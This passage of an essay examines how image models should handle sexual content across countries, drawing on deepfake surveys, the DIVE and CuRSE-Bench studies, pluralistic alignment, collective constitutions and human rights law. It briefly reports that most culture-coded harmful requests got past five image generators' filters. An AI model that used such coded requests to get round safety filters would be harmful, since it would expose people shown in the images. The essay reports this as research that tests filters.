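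The artists objected mainly to who had set the limits. One of them asked who defines what is "safe for work", and several suspected that the models were conservative because OpenAI had built them for offices. Two years later, OpenAI set adult mode aside as it turned towards business customers, which gives that suspicion some support. The artists lived under the same national law as the company and still rejected its idea of decency, so a rule that matches a country's laws may not match the values of everyone who lives there.

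## Do people in different countries disagree as much as their laws do?

Some countries' laws on sexual images are very old and may not match what people there think today. In the countries that researchers have surveyed, people's views on sexual deepfakes differ much less than their laws do. They probably disagree a lot about explicit material that everyone involved consented to, but the evidence for that is indirect.

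### A ten-country survey on sexual deepfakes

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, which the polling firm YouGov ran in May and June 2023. Only 28% of respondents knew even a little about sexual deepfakes, so the questionnaire first explained that AI can put someone's face on a pornographic actor's body. It then asked them to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the statement that people "shouldn't get upset" if someone makes a digitally altered video of them, such as fake porn, without their permission.

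In every country, at least half of the respondents chose 1.

| Country | Law on fabricated sexual images in 2023, according to Umbach and colleagues | Mean answer (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Spain | None | 1.4 |
| Belgium, Mexico, Netherlands | None | 1.5 |
| Poland | None | 1.6 |
| France | None | 1.7 |
| Australia | Crime in some states and territories; national civil scheme | 1.8 |
| South Korea | Banned, along with all other pornography | 1.8 |
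| United States | Crime in four states | 1.8 |

"None" may be too strong for France, which already punished people for publishing some undisclosed photomontages. But opinion clearly didn't follow the law. The three countries with specific laws had the highest means, although 1.8 is still strong disagreement. South Korea bans pornography altogether, yet it had the same mean as Australia and the United States, which don't.

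The question can't separate people who object from people who object fiercely, though, because the statement is easy to reject and so many answers are at the bottom of the scale. The statement also mentions fake porn and lack of permission together, so someone who thinks all pornography is wrong and someone who cares only about consent would both choose 1.

Other answers partly indicate which reason mattered. Umbach and colleagues also asked respondents whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Respondents rated secretly filming or photographing someone 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake of an ordinary person, and posting real images 0.27 points higher than sharing deepfakes. A real image and a fake one can be equally explicit, so explicitness alone doesn't explain these gaps. Ratings were almost the same whether the deepfake showed a celebrity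 or an ordinary person. Respondents in every country were most lenient about watching deepfakes.

The survey also invited comments, which seem to show larger national differences. About 61% of relevant French comments condemned sexual deepfakes, compared with 26% of South Korean ones. But 55% of the South Koreans who commented called for tougher laws, which does not suggest tolerance. These percentages are weak evidence, though, because the two researchers who sorted the comments agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict.

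A smaller study, *Violation of my body*, gave 315 people in the United States short scenarios about fabricated images and asked more directly for the reasons behind their judgments. Lack of consent was the most common reason for calling an act unacceptable. Participants judged intimate partners who made such images less harshly than strangers, but only if the partner meant no harm. People in China may think similarly. Umbach and colleagues report that a 2023 study there, of people familiar with deepfakes, found that informed consent made deepfakes more acceptable.

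People's experience of image-based sexual abuse may vary more between countries than their opinion of it. According to *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), almost a quarter of respondents in a multinational survey had experienced such abuse, which includes threats to share intimate images. Rates were lowest in European countries.

### Pornography and sexual morality

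People who agree about image 2, the sexual deepfake made without consent, may still disagree about image 1, the explicit picture of an adult who consented, or image 4, the explicit picture of an invented adult. Their views on those two images depend on what they think of explicit material itself.

Broader surveys of sexual morality suggest very large differences. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 40 countries in 2013 about sex between unmarried adults, more than 90% in Indonesia, Jordan and Pakistan called it morally unacceptable, compared with fewer than 10% in France and Germany. Opinion and law match more closely on this issue, since Indonesia's new Criminal Code also punishes sex outside marriage.

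Attitudes toward premarital sex are an imperfect guide to attitudes toward pornography, because many people accept premarital sex but reject pornography. In a 2018 Gallup poll, 43% of US adults said pornography was morally acceptable. Most Americans therefore did not endorse material that their law largely permits, though people can consider something immoral without wanting to ban it.

Together, these surveys suggest that people in different countries disagree more about explicitness than about consent. This isn't settled, because the surveys covered different countries and asked different kinds of question. A better test would describe all four example images to people in Jakarta and Copenhagen and ask about each one, so that explicitness and consent varied separately.

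### What DIVE found about explicit pictures

A safety reviewer at an AI company judges pictures rather than the descriptions given to survey respondents. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) collected people's reactions to pictures in a dataset called DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), which contains 1,000 requests to image models, each paired with the resulting picture. The researchers classed 300 of the pairs as sexually explicit, 250 as violent and 450 as biased. Many requests look innocent, such as "woman in maid outfit", because they came from a contest to get unsafe pictures out of models without openly asking for them.

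The 637 raters came from 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age band and ethnicity, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. Each person rated about 50 pictures on a five-point scale, first for how harmful they found each one and then for how harmful they thought others would find it.

All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and their ethnic labels are poor substitutes for countries. The "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians, and the "East Asian" group included people who had registered as Middle Eastern.

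Differences between groups were real but mostly small. A woman's rating had a 55% chance of being higher than a man's, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 57% for Black raters compared with white raters, and only 50.3% for the youngest compared with the oldest. These gaps narrowed when people estimated how harmful others would find a picture.

To see how this might affect moderation, Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. They counted the pictures that a panel from one group would probably flag and a panel of everyone else would pass. In each category, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 pictures that panels of men would pass, so at most 14 of the 300 explicit pictures. South Asian raters also flagged several explicit pictures that others did not, while age made no large difference. Ethnic differences were largest for the 450 biased pictures, where South Asian,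 Latinx and Black panels flagged 24 to 28 that others would pass.

Even these figures probably overstate disagreement about ordinary AI pictures, because the researchers favoured examples that had divided trained reviewers. The raters also judged harm, not whether a company should refuse the request. They were not told whether a real person had agreed to appear, so DIVE is useful mainly for cases like image 4 and can't show whether people agree about image 2.

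### What CuRSE-Bench can show with AI judges

Some pictures offend only people who know a local symbol. In China, for instance, a green hat means that a man's wife is unfaithful, so a photo of a man in a green cap beside his wife and her colleague can be an insult. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated safety judges miss such meanings.

The researchers, at a South Korean university, gathered documented examples from East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East, Europe, North America and South America. They used an AI model to turn these into 10,709 requests for everyday scenes, 681 of them in the sexual harm category. Another 2,648 requests, with harms that people anywhere should recognise, served as controls. Native speakers reviewed the culture-specific requests, and the researchers dropped any that the reviewers did not confirm as harmful.

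The regional judges in the main test, however, were all versions of one language model, Qwen3.5-27B, rather than people. The instructions for the Middle East judge described a fictional anthropologist, Dr. Amina Haddad, and included a paragraph of regional knowledge. A "culture-blind" version received no such background. Each version scored, from 0 to 10, how strongly a described scene fitted a stated type of harm.

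The matching regional persona gave culture-specific scenes an average of 7.74, compared with 6.92 from the culture-blind judge. Their scores on the controls were almost identical, so the personas were not simply harsher on everything. When Jang and colleagues gave the East Asian persona Europe's knowledge paragraph, its average on East Asian scenes fell from 7.67 to 7.16, which was lower than the 7.45 it gave with no regional knowledge.

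This pattern does not hold for sexual content. Regional personas scored culture-specific sexual scenes 0.90 points higher than the culture-blind judge did, but they also scored the sexual controls 0.70 points higher. Much of the difference may therefore arise because the model treats sexual content as more serious whenever it is told to consider a region. That could reflect real local norms or stereotypes in the training data, and the benchmark can't separate the two.

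After Jang and colleagues grouped closely related requests, the gap for sexual scenes was 1.38 points in East Asia, 1.22 in the Middle East and 0.15 in Europe. They warn against reading these gaps as a ranking of how conservative each region is, because the gap measures only how much a model's score changes when it receives regional context. North America's figure is based on just ten sexual requests.

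These scores also don't measure attitudes to explicitness, because the culture-specific requests exclude nudity. The sexual category mixes decency with consent. Its South Korean background includes clocks and phone chargers that can hide cameras, while its Middle Eastern background concerns modesty and family reputation. Someone in Denmark might not recognise the hidden camera but would presumably object once told what it was.

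AI personas are useful for finding weaknesses in a filter. In a separate test, 96.3% of a sample of the culture-specific requests got past both the text and image filters of five image generators. This supports the worry that filters would miss image 3, the picture without nudity that exposes someone in her community.

But the personas can't measure how many people in Cairo or Seoul would object to a picture, or how much they would disagree with each other. Rastogi and colleagues tried a similar substitution with DIVE, telling a small Google model to rate pictures as a member of a particular demographic group would. Its scores had a correlation of only about 0.23 with the real group's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. A larger model might do better. The CuRSE-Bench result is also sensitive to wording. In a pilot, the gap disappeared when the researchers told every judge to consider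 coded meanings and warned the personas not to inflate their scores.

### Disagreement within countries and between them

Opinions about sexual deepfakes vary far more within countries than between them. In most of the ten countries that Umbach and colleagues surveyed, individual answers to the question about getting upset typically differed from the national mean by more than a point, while the highest and lowest national means were only 0.4 points apart. A rough calculation from the published means and standard errors suggests that country accounts for only one or two per cent of the variation.

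Gender mattered about as much as the largest national difference. Men agreed more than women, by 0.34 points, that people shouldn't get upset. Women scored 0.58 points higher than men on whether watching a deepfake of a celebrity should be a crime, on a scale from −2 to 2. A policy that treated each country as having one opinion would overlook these differences between men and women.

DIVE found a similar pattern within its two countries. It measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.24 across all raters, 0.25 among women and 0.24 among men, so two women agreed hardly more than two random raters. The most cohesive group it identified, Black raters aged 18 to 27, reached 0.33. These figures cover violence and bias as well as sex.

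Nationality matters more to people's views on sexual morality, at least between countries as different as Indonesia and France. If more than 90% of people in one country reject premarital sex and fewer than 10% do in another, nationality predicts a person's answer very well. The deepfake survey's finding that country plays a small role therefore shouldn't be extended to image 1 or image 4.

### Whose views the samples leave out

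The deepfake survey covered ten countries, six of them European. It did not include Indonesia, Malaysia, India, Pakistan, Egypt, Uganda or Tanzania, so it can't show whether people who live under the decency laws most often used against women share the broad objection to sexual deepfakes. Chayn's interviews include people in Pakistan, but they are not an opinion survey. OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people is too small to describe many countries separately.

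DIVE's raters spoke fluent English, had at least some technical or college education, and had volunteered for studies with harmful content. People who think nobody should look at explicit pictures are unlikely to volunteer to rate them, so the sample may be missing the strongest supporters of decency laws. Data for training image models can have a similar bias. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used raters hired through a commercial annotation company to judge pictures for harmlessness and other qualities, and most of them had at least a college-level education.

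CuRSE-Bench covers a wider range of countries, but its 26 native-speaker reviewers included only three Indonesians, two Egyptians and one person from the United Arab Emirates. It groups Pakistan's examples under the Middle East, and no reviewer came from Pakistan. It leaves out sub-Saharan Africa, and all its requests are in English.

Researchers can recruit more widely than this. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada et al., 2026) recruited 212 people in 16 countries, including Indonesia, Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya, through the same platform as DIVE. They judged whether behaviour in pictures followed local norms, broke them or had no special meaning. The pictures were about matters such as gifts and greetings, not sex, but the method could be applied to image 3.

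Models are also a poor replacement for the people missing from the surveys. Yerukola and colleagues gave 21 models pairs of pictures that differed in one culturally important detail. The best, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified both pictures correctly in only 25.3% of pairs. The models did worst on countries such as India, Indonesia and Kenya, where the surveys also have the least data on human opinion. Newer models may have improved.

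## What can pluralistic alignment settle?

Separate rules for each country would not be enough, because opinions about sexual images also vary widely within countries. Researchers in pluralistic alignment therefore look for ways to make a single model serve people who disagree. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three such ways, called Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. They had language models in mind but expected the definitions to work for other systems too. An image model has fewer options than a chatbot, since it can only make the requested picture, make a different one or refuse.

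### Presenting every reasonable answer

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the user the full set of reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may exclude answers on other grounds, such as safety.

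Presenting the range of reasonable answers works well for questions about sexual images. A user who asks a chatbot whether explicit pictures of invented adults are wrong could get George's answer, Mill's and MacKinnon's, and then decide between them. But when a user asks for such a picture (image 4), the reasonable responses include making it and refusing, and the model can't do both. Supplying the picture with a note about George's objections still gives Mill's followers the outcome they wanted over the objections of George's. The same problem arises with image 1, the explicit picture of an adult who agreed.

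A note would be even less help to the woman in image 2, the sexual deepfake, because the model would already have made the picture. For image 3, the non-nude picture that exposes someone in her community, the answer depends on whom the developer surveys. People in Copenhagen might see no reasonable objection to showing a woman without her headscarf, while people in her home town might see several.

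Engineers have made progress with this form of pluralism in text. An earlier system combined answers from several models, each representing a community, and needed another model to summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to present several perspectives. An image generator can't combine opposing views the way a paragraph can, because it can't both draw a nude and refuse to draw it.

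### Following a chosen perspective

A steerable model answers from whatever perspective it is given, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture's outlook. Sorensen and colleagues write its response as M(x, a), where x is the request and a is the attribute that specifies the perspective. The model is steerably pluralistic if the response faithfully reflects a.

Letting each user choose a setting works best for image 4. Two adults in the same city can choose different settings, and neither decides what the other may see. This approach could also work for image 1 if the provider had reliable evidence of consent. But it isn't neutral between Mill and George, because it already treats the matter as private, as Mill does. George's complaint is about the culture everyone has to share, and a setting that keeps explicit pictures off his own screen doesn't address it.

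Steerable pluralism is a problem for image 2 because the user usually supplies the attribute that steers the model. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the approach as emphasising "user sovereignty". A man who wants a picture of his colleague undressed could choose a perspective from which private deepfakes are harmless, and a faithfully steered model would make the picture.

Image 3 suggests taking the attribute from the person shown instead. The model would need information about who she is and what she would accept, and she isn't there to provide it. Her community's standards would be a poor substitute, because her neighbours might object to a photograph she wants to publish.

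Steering by country has a similar weakness. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both cultural alignment and personalisation as steerable pluralism, but the two can conflict. If an artist in Jakarta asks for an explicit drawing, a model steered to Indonesian opinion might refuse, while one steered to the artist's own values might draw it. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that steering by broad attributes can stereotype the people it is meant to represent.

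Sorensen and colleagues would let users steer models only within an acceptable range, which would exclude some perspectives, such as hate speech. A provider could easily put image 2 outside that range. The protection would then come from whoever set the range, and Sorensen and colleagues admit that the choice of range can be subjective or arbitrary.

### Matching the spread of views in a population

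A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give a particular response as the members of a chosen population are. If G is the population, then for every request x and response y:

P(M gives y | x) = P(a member of G gives y | x)

Suppose that 15% of a population would let a user undress a colleague in a photograph and 85% would refuse. These figures are invented. A matched model that received 1,000 such requests would, on average, treat them as follows:

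- 1,000 × 0.15 = 150 requests granted, each producing a sexual deepfake
- 1,000 × 0.85 = 850 requests refused

A refusal wouldn't protect the colleague for long, because the user could ask again, as the queer artists did when DALL-E 3 refused their requests. If each attempt independently had a 15% chance of producing a deepfake, the chance of getting at least one in n attempts would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ, or about 56% after five attempts and 80% after ten.

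The model would represent the population accurately but would still do wrong to the people in those 150 pictures. Only the user and the model take part in the exchange, so nobody asks the colleague for her consent. Even if she had answered the survey, her refusal would have counted no more than a stranger's permission. The 15% are entitled to their opinion about deepfakes, but they can't consent on her behalf.

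Matching also does badly on the other images. If 60% of people would allow image 4, the model would randomly refuse 400 of every 1,000 adults and make explicit pictures for the other 600, which would satisfy neither Mill's followers nor George's. It would also refuse some requests for image 1 at random, even though the person in it had agreed. If 95% of a worldwide population saw nothing wrong with image 3, the model would make 950 of every 1,000 such pictures.

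Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating a population, for instance to try out a survey, and did not propose it for setting rules on sexual images. They say that randomness is undesirable where developers need tight control over a model. They also acknowledge that a model matched to a population will repeat common opinions more often even when these are harmful, and suggest restricting it to reasonable answers.

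That restriction might lead the model to refuse all 1,000 requests. But 15% of a population could count as a "significant swath", so their answer may not be unreasonable just because most people disagree. The developer would need another reason to exclude it, such as the colleague's right to refuse. The developer would also have to choose which population to consider. The people who rated pictures for DIVE, for example, all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

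The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness gives little support to defending the matched model as a fair lottery over the colleague's picture. Broome holds that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk on randomness in algorithmic decisions, draws on his theory to argue that randomness can be morally important. The theory makes sense of a lottery for a scarce medicine when several patients have equal claims to it. But the colleague has a claim not to be used in this way, while the user has only a wish to use her, which a lottery would treat as a weaker claim to the same thing.

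### Anthropic's constitution from the public

Developers can also ask people which rules a model should follow. An early attempt was *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. It built on a method that trains a model using a written list of principles, called a constitution.

The researchers recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

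To select the principles, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into groups that voted alike, which produced two groups. The score of a statement s is the product of the estimated shares of each group that agree with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Multiplying gives a statement a low score if either group rejects it, however popular it is with the other. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, which set the cut-off score at 0.723.

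Here is how three rules on sexual images might score, again with invented figures.

| Proposed rule | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never make a sexual picture of a real person who has not agreed | 95% | 90% | 0.855 | Included |
| Make explicit pictures of invented adults for adults who ask | 85% | 30% | 0.255 | Left out |
| Refuse explicit pictures of invented adults | 10% | 65% | 0.065 | Left out |

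If group A were twice as large as group B, two-thirds of all participants would support the second rule, and it would still fail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly right, because a majority in one group can't outvote the other. The drawback is that the constitution would contain no rule about image 4. If a user asked for the image, the response would depend on the model's earlier training or its developer's decision.

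The measure also protects only people who vote alike. Women at risk from image 3 might be few and might vote with different groups on everything else, so their objection might barely change either group's share. A sample of American adults would probably include very few of them.

Editing a rule can easily exclude people outside the conversation. A participant submitted "Never sexually harass", and the researchers rewrote it as "The AI should never sexually harass users" to put it into a suitable format. Nothing suggests that they meant to narrow it, but the new wording leaves out a woman whose colleague uses an image model to undress her, because she is not a user.

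The final constitution, written with public input, overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's across all nine dimensions tested, and performed about equally well on language and mathematics. However, Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and sexual images involve many such conflicts. For example, "be as helpful to the user as possible" conflicts with "do not harass" when a user wants a deepfake.

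### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI tried a different method, comparing people's judgments with rules it had already written. For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed chatbot responses to invented requests. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each person saw five to twenty requests, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking.

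GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Participants did not read the Spec themselves, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of them approved of its rules. The figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation.

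Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that a large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI deferred the change because it needed more research and product work. LLMBase gives the same account.

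OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the participants, who judged responses one at a time without weighing erotica against children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. But that argument leaves the company to decide which public preferences to adopt. OpenAI announced its adult mode two months later and has since shelved it, and public support for erotica doesn't seem to have determined either decision.

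The study provides little evidence about image 2. OpenAI drew its requests from a list of Spec principles. The list included the rule against erotica and gore but no separate principle on privacy or real people's likenesses, though its broad heading "Stay in bounds" could cover them. Support for erotica among consenting adults is not evidence of support for deepfakes.

### What CoVal shows about adding up preferences

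In January 2026, OpenAI researchers returned to these data and published the participants' reasons along with their judgments in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For each request, people had rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The dataset covers 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. A shorter version, CoVal-core, usually keeps the four highest-rated criteria that are compatible, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. When they tested both versions on new responses, people preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable for predicting what any individual wants.

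The results depend on how researchers combine the ratings. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Imagine that 16 people give "do what the user asks" an average of 6, while one woman writes "do not alter a picture of someone who has not agreed" and rates it 10. Nobody else sees her criterion. Three ways of comparing the two give different results:

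| Method | "Do what the user asks" | "Do not alter a picture of someone who has not agreed" |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6 | 10 |
| CoVal's weighting for the full version | 6 × 2 = 12 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Sum of all ratings | 6 × 16 = 96 | 10 |

The woman's criterion wins only under the first method, even though people's opinions are the same in every row. Hitzig and colleagues say that there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences, and that each method favours a different idea of alignment.

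CoVal also contains evidence that a crowd can protect people outside the conversation. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The women who might apply are not part of the conversation, but participants still wanted the model to challenge the stereotype and not to encourage men-only job advertisements. They rejected the idea that the model should help the manager as long as its advice was legal.

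People asked about image 2 would probably defend the woman in much the same way, because respondents in the ten-country survey strongly objected to deepfakes. Their response to image 3 is less certain, because they may not recognise that someone is in danger.

Schuster and Kilov's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) argues more broadly that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and constitutional AI cannot adequately justify morally controversial outputs as either likely to be right or politically legitimate. This criticism applies most strongly to image 4, on which people disagree deeply and reasonably. It applies less to image 2, where the woman's refusal would matter even if every participant had voted to ignore it.

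### When majority rule gives no answer

Social choice theory studies how groups can combine individual preferences into a decision. In one of the field's oldest results, the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that majority preferences can be inconsistent even when every voter's preferences are consistent.

Suppose a provider asks three equally large groups to rank three policies. It could make no explicit pictures, only pictures of invented adults (image 4), or pictures of both invented adults and real adults who agreed (images 1 and 4). The groups are invented, but their reasons are plausible:

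| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral conservatives, who want as little explicit material as possible | None | Invented only | Both |
| Cautious liberals, who worry that users will forge consent | Invented only | Both | None |
| Performers, who want to license their likeness and fear competition from invented people | Both | None | Invented only |

Two-thirds of people prefer "none" to "invented only", two-thirds prefer "invented only" to "both", and two-thirds prefer "both" to "none". Whichever policy the provider adopts, most people would prefer one of the others. If the provider holds a vote between two policies and then a vote between the winner and the third, it can make any of the three win by choosing which two go first.

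The economist Amartya Sen found a problem closer to this subject in his 1970 paper *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. Sen imagined a prude, a lewd person and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, but he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd person to it. The lewd person's first choice is that the prude reads it, because it might do the prude good, and his second is to read it himself.

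Suppose the lewd person and the prude may each decide whether to read the book himself. The lewd person would rather read it than have nobody read it, so his reading it ranks above nobody reading it. The prude would rather have nobody read it than read it himself, so nobody reading it ranks above his reading it. The lewd person reading it therefore ranks above the prude reading it, but both men would prefer that the prude read it. So a rule can't always respect private choices and also always follow preferences that everyone shares.

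The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. Hart would have ignored such preferences, and a provider that did the same would have an easy answer on image 4. But George would deny that his concern for the shared culture is mere nosiness. Social choice theory can show what follows from counting or ignoring his preference, but not which is right.

Majority rule has another weakness for images 2 and 3, because an ordinary vote counts everyone equally, no matter how much they have at stake. A user who can't get a picture loses some entertainment, while a woman in Pakistan may lose her education or her safety. Thousands of people with mild preferences can outvote her, even if none of them wishes her harm.

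### Gabriel on fair principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than for the correct morality. He argues that even developers who found the correct morality could not convince everyone by evidence and reason alone, so building it into AI would impose their values on people who reasonably disagree.

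Human rights are one possible basis for agreement, since Gabriel thinks they may command the kind of overlapping consensus Rawls described. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, others because they see them as a contract between citizens and the state. Other people's preferences also can't simply outweigh a right. In the worked example, a right not to appear in sexual images without consent would protect the colleague whether 15% or 90% of the population disagreed.

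Gabriel would not leave the choice of principles entirely to each country. Some practices are oppressive or harmful even where they have wide support, and developers may need to limit how people use AI for them. This could justify refusing to make image 2 in countries that permit it. Making image 4 in countries that forbid it would be harder to justify, because an adult's right to an explicit picture has much less international support.

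Gabriel himself acknowledges that rights against being harmed are widely accepted but leave many questions open, while more demanding rights have less support. He also notes that human rights mainly govern how states treat people. In reply, he cites the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks rights should protect people against "standard threats", which change over time. An app that lets any pupil make a fake nude image of a classmate seems a good example of a new standard threat.

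The last difficulty is that agreement on a word can hide disagreement about its meaning. Indonesia's communications minister called deepfakes a violation of dignity, and British officials would presumably agree. A follower of George could say that pornography violates a performer's dignity even if she agreed to make it. They can all appeal to dignity to reach the same conclusion about image 2 and still disagree about image 1.

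Gabriel's second approach borrows Rawls's veil of ignorance. People choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so they can't favour themselves. Someone behind the veil might turn out to be the man requesting a deepfake or the woman in it. She stands to lose much more than he does, so it would be rational to forbid image 2. The same reasoning supports some protection against image 3, though people would also consider the risk of losing harmless photographs of their friends.

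The veil is less decisive for image 4. A person who might turn out to be either George or Mill could accept private access for adults and protection for unwilling viewers, because each side would get part of what it wants. But George could reject the exercise itself, because it requires him to set aside his belief that pornography corrupts people, which is his whole reason for wanting a ban.

Gabriel's later work deals more directly with people outside the conversation. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that telling AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties. It describes alignment as treating claims fairly. On this view, an image request involves the person shown as well as the user, and possibly the community that will see the picture. In an essay for the American Academy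 of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel adds that justice requires particular attention to how AI affects the worst-off. That is a reason to ask women like those in Chayn's study what endangers them, even if they are a tiny share of a model's users.

### Limits that users cannot change

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues applied a similar idea to personalisation in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). They wanted users to benefit from models that fit their values, but saw risks to users and society, including malicious use. They proposed three tiers of control. Governments and international bodies would set restrictions that nobody could remove, organisations could add their own rules, and users could adjust the model only within both sets of limits.

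This arrangement suits the difference between images 2 and 4. An upper-tier restriction could rule out sexual deepfakes, while users choose in their settings whether to allow explicit pictures of invented adults. OpenAI was thinking along these lines in 2024. In an NPR interview about erotica, published by Michigan Public (2024), Joanne Jang, who helped write the Model Spec, said she wanted users to have as much control as possible without violating the law or other people's rights. She said deepfakes were "out of the question".

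*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) favours standards that people could agree on despite their different values. According to the paper, if people can't agree about an AI system that has little effect on others, they lose only the benefits of cooperating. Disagreement is more dangerous when the system imposes substantial harm on others. Images 2 and 3 can substantially harm an identifiable person, so leaving them to each user's values is hard to defend.

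George and MacKinnon would say that image 4 also imposes harm by damaging the culture or keeping women unequal. If they are right, the restriction on it should also be one that users can't change. So the division between private settings and fixed limits depends on a disputed view of harm, although the evidence of harm to a particular person is much stronger for images 2 and 3.

Kirk and colleagues' top tier also works best when governments agree. Indonesia forbids providers from supplying image 4, while Britain generally allows it for adults. A provider that treats both laws as fixed limits still has to decide whether Indonesia's should apply to a user in London.

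## Which rule should a provider follow when laws conflict?

A provider whose users live under conflicting laws has at least five rules to choose from:

1. Obey the law of the country where the user is (local law).
2. Apply the strictest law found anywhere to every user (strictest law).
3. Apply the company's own values to every user (company values).
4. Follow international human rights standards (human rights).
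5. Require the consent of any real person shown, everywhere, and let explicitness vary by country or user (consent).

### The best case for each rule

Following local law is the most democratic option. Legislators answer to the people who live under their laws, at least where elections are free, and a foreign company does not. Users can look up the rule and campaign to change it. Following local law also keeps the provider's local staff from risking prison for a decision made at headquarters.

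The strictest-law rule is easy to run, because the provider needs only one model and one set of filters. Users often get around geoblocks with software that hides their location, which doesn't work against a worldwide limit. If a picture made in Texas would endanger a woman in Lahore, the limit protects her too.

The case for letting providers follow their own values is that they make the pictures. Few people would expect a human illustrator to draw a customer's colleague naked just because the law allowed it. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models won't settle ethical trade-offs alone, so people have to write the rules down where others can dispute them. Competition could also help, since adults who dislike one company's limits can try another company. But app stores and payment networks reduce that choice by imposing similar limits on many companies.

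A provider can cite human rights standards, which are a better basis for its rules than its staff's opinions. Indonesia, France and the United States have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects privacy and free expression.

The consent rule protects someone who takes no part in the conversation between user and model, and it lets countries and users decide the more contested question of how explicit images may be. Blum-Dumontet wants platforms to adopt such a rule in their global policies instead of following each country's law. The broad form of the rule covers any realistic picture of an identifiable person. A narrow form would cover only sexual pictures, so it would allow image 3, the picture without nudity that exposes someone in her community.

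### Public morals in human rights law

Article 17 of the Covenant protects people against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy and unlawful attacks on their reputation. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas, including pictures. Under Article 19(3), a state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets three conditions:

1. A law provides for it.
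2. It serves a listed purpose: respect for other people's rights or reputations, or the protection of national security, public order, public health or morals.
3. It is necessary for that purpose, which includes being proportionate to it.

The Covenant therefore recognises the aims of both kinds of law. Consent-based laws protect the rights of others, and morality-based laws protect public morals.

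*General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interprets these conditions. The law must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids and must not give officials unlimited discretion. The government must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work. Limits that protect morals "must be based on principles not deriving exclusively from a single tradition". The Committee's interpretations don't strictly bind governments, but courts and companies often rely on them.

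Indonesia's Article 407 would be hard to justify under this test. Its aim is permitted, but its standard of decency, which varies with time and place, may be too imprecise. The government would also have to explain why an age check is not enough when an adult privately asks for an explicit picture of an invented person (image 4). A ban on the sexual deepfake (image 2) is much easier to justify because the government can name the person the ban protects and the right at stake.

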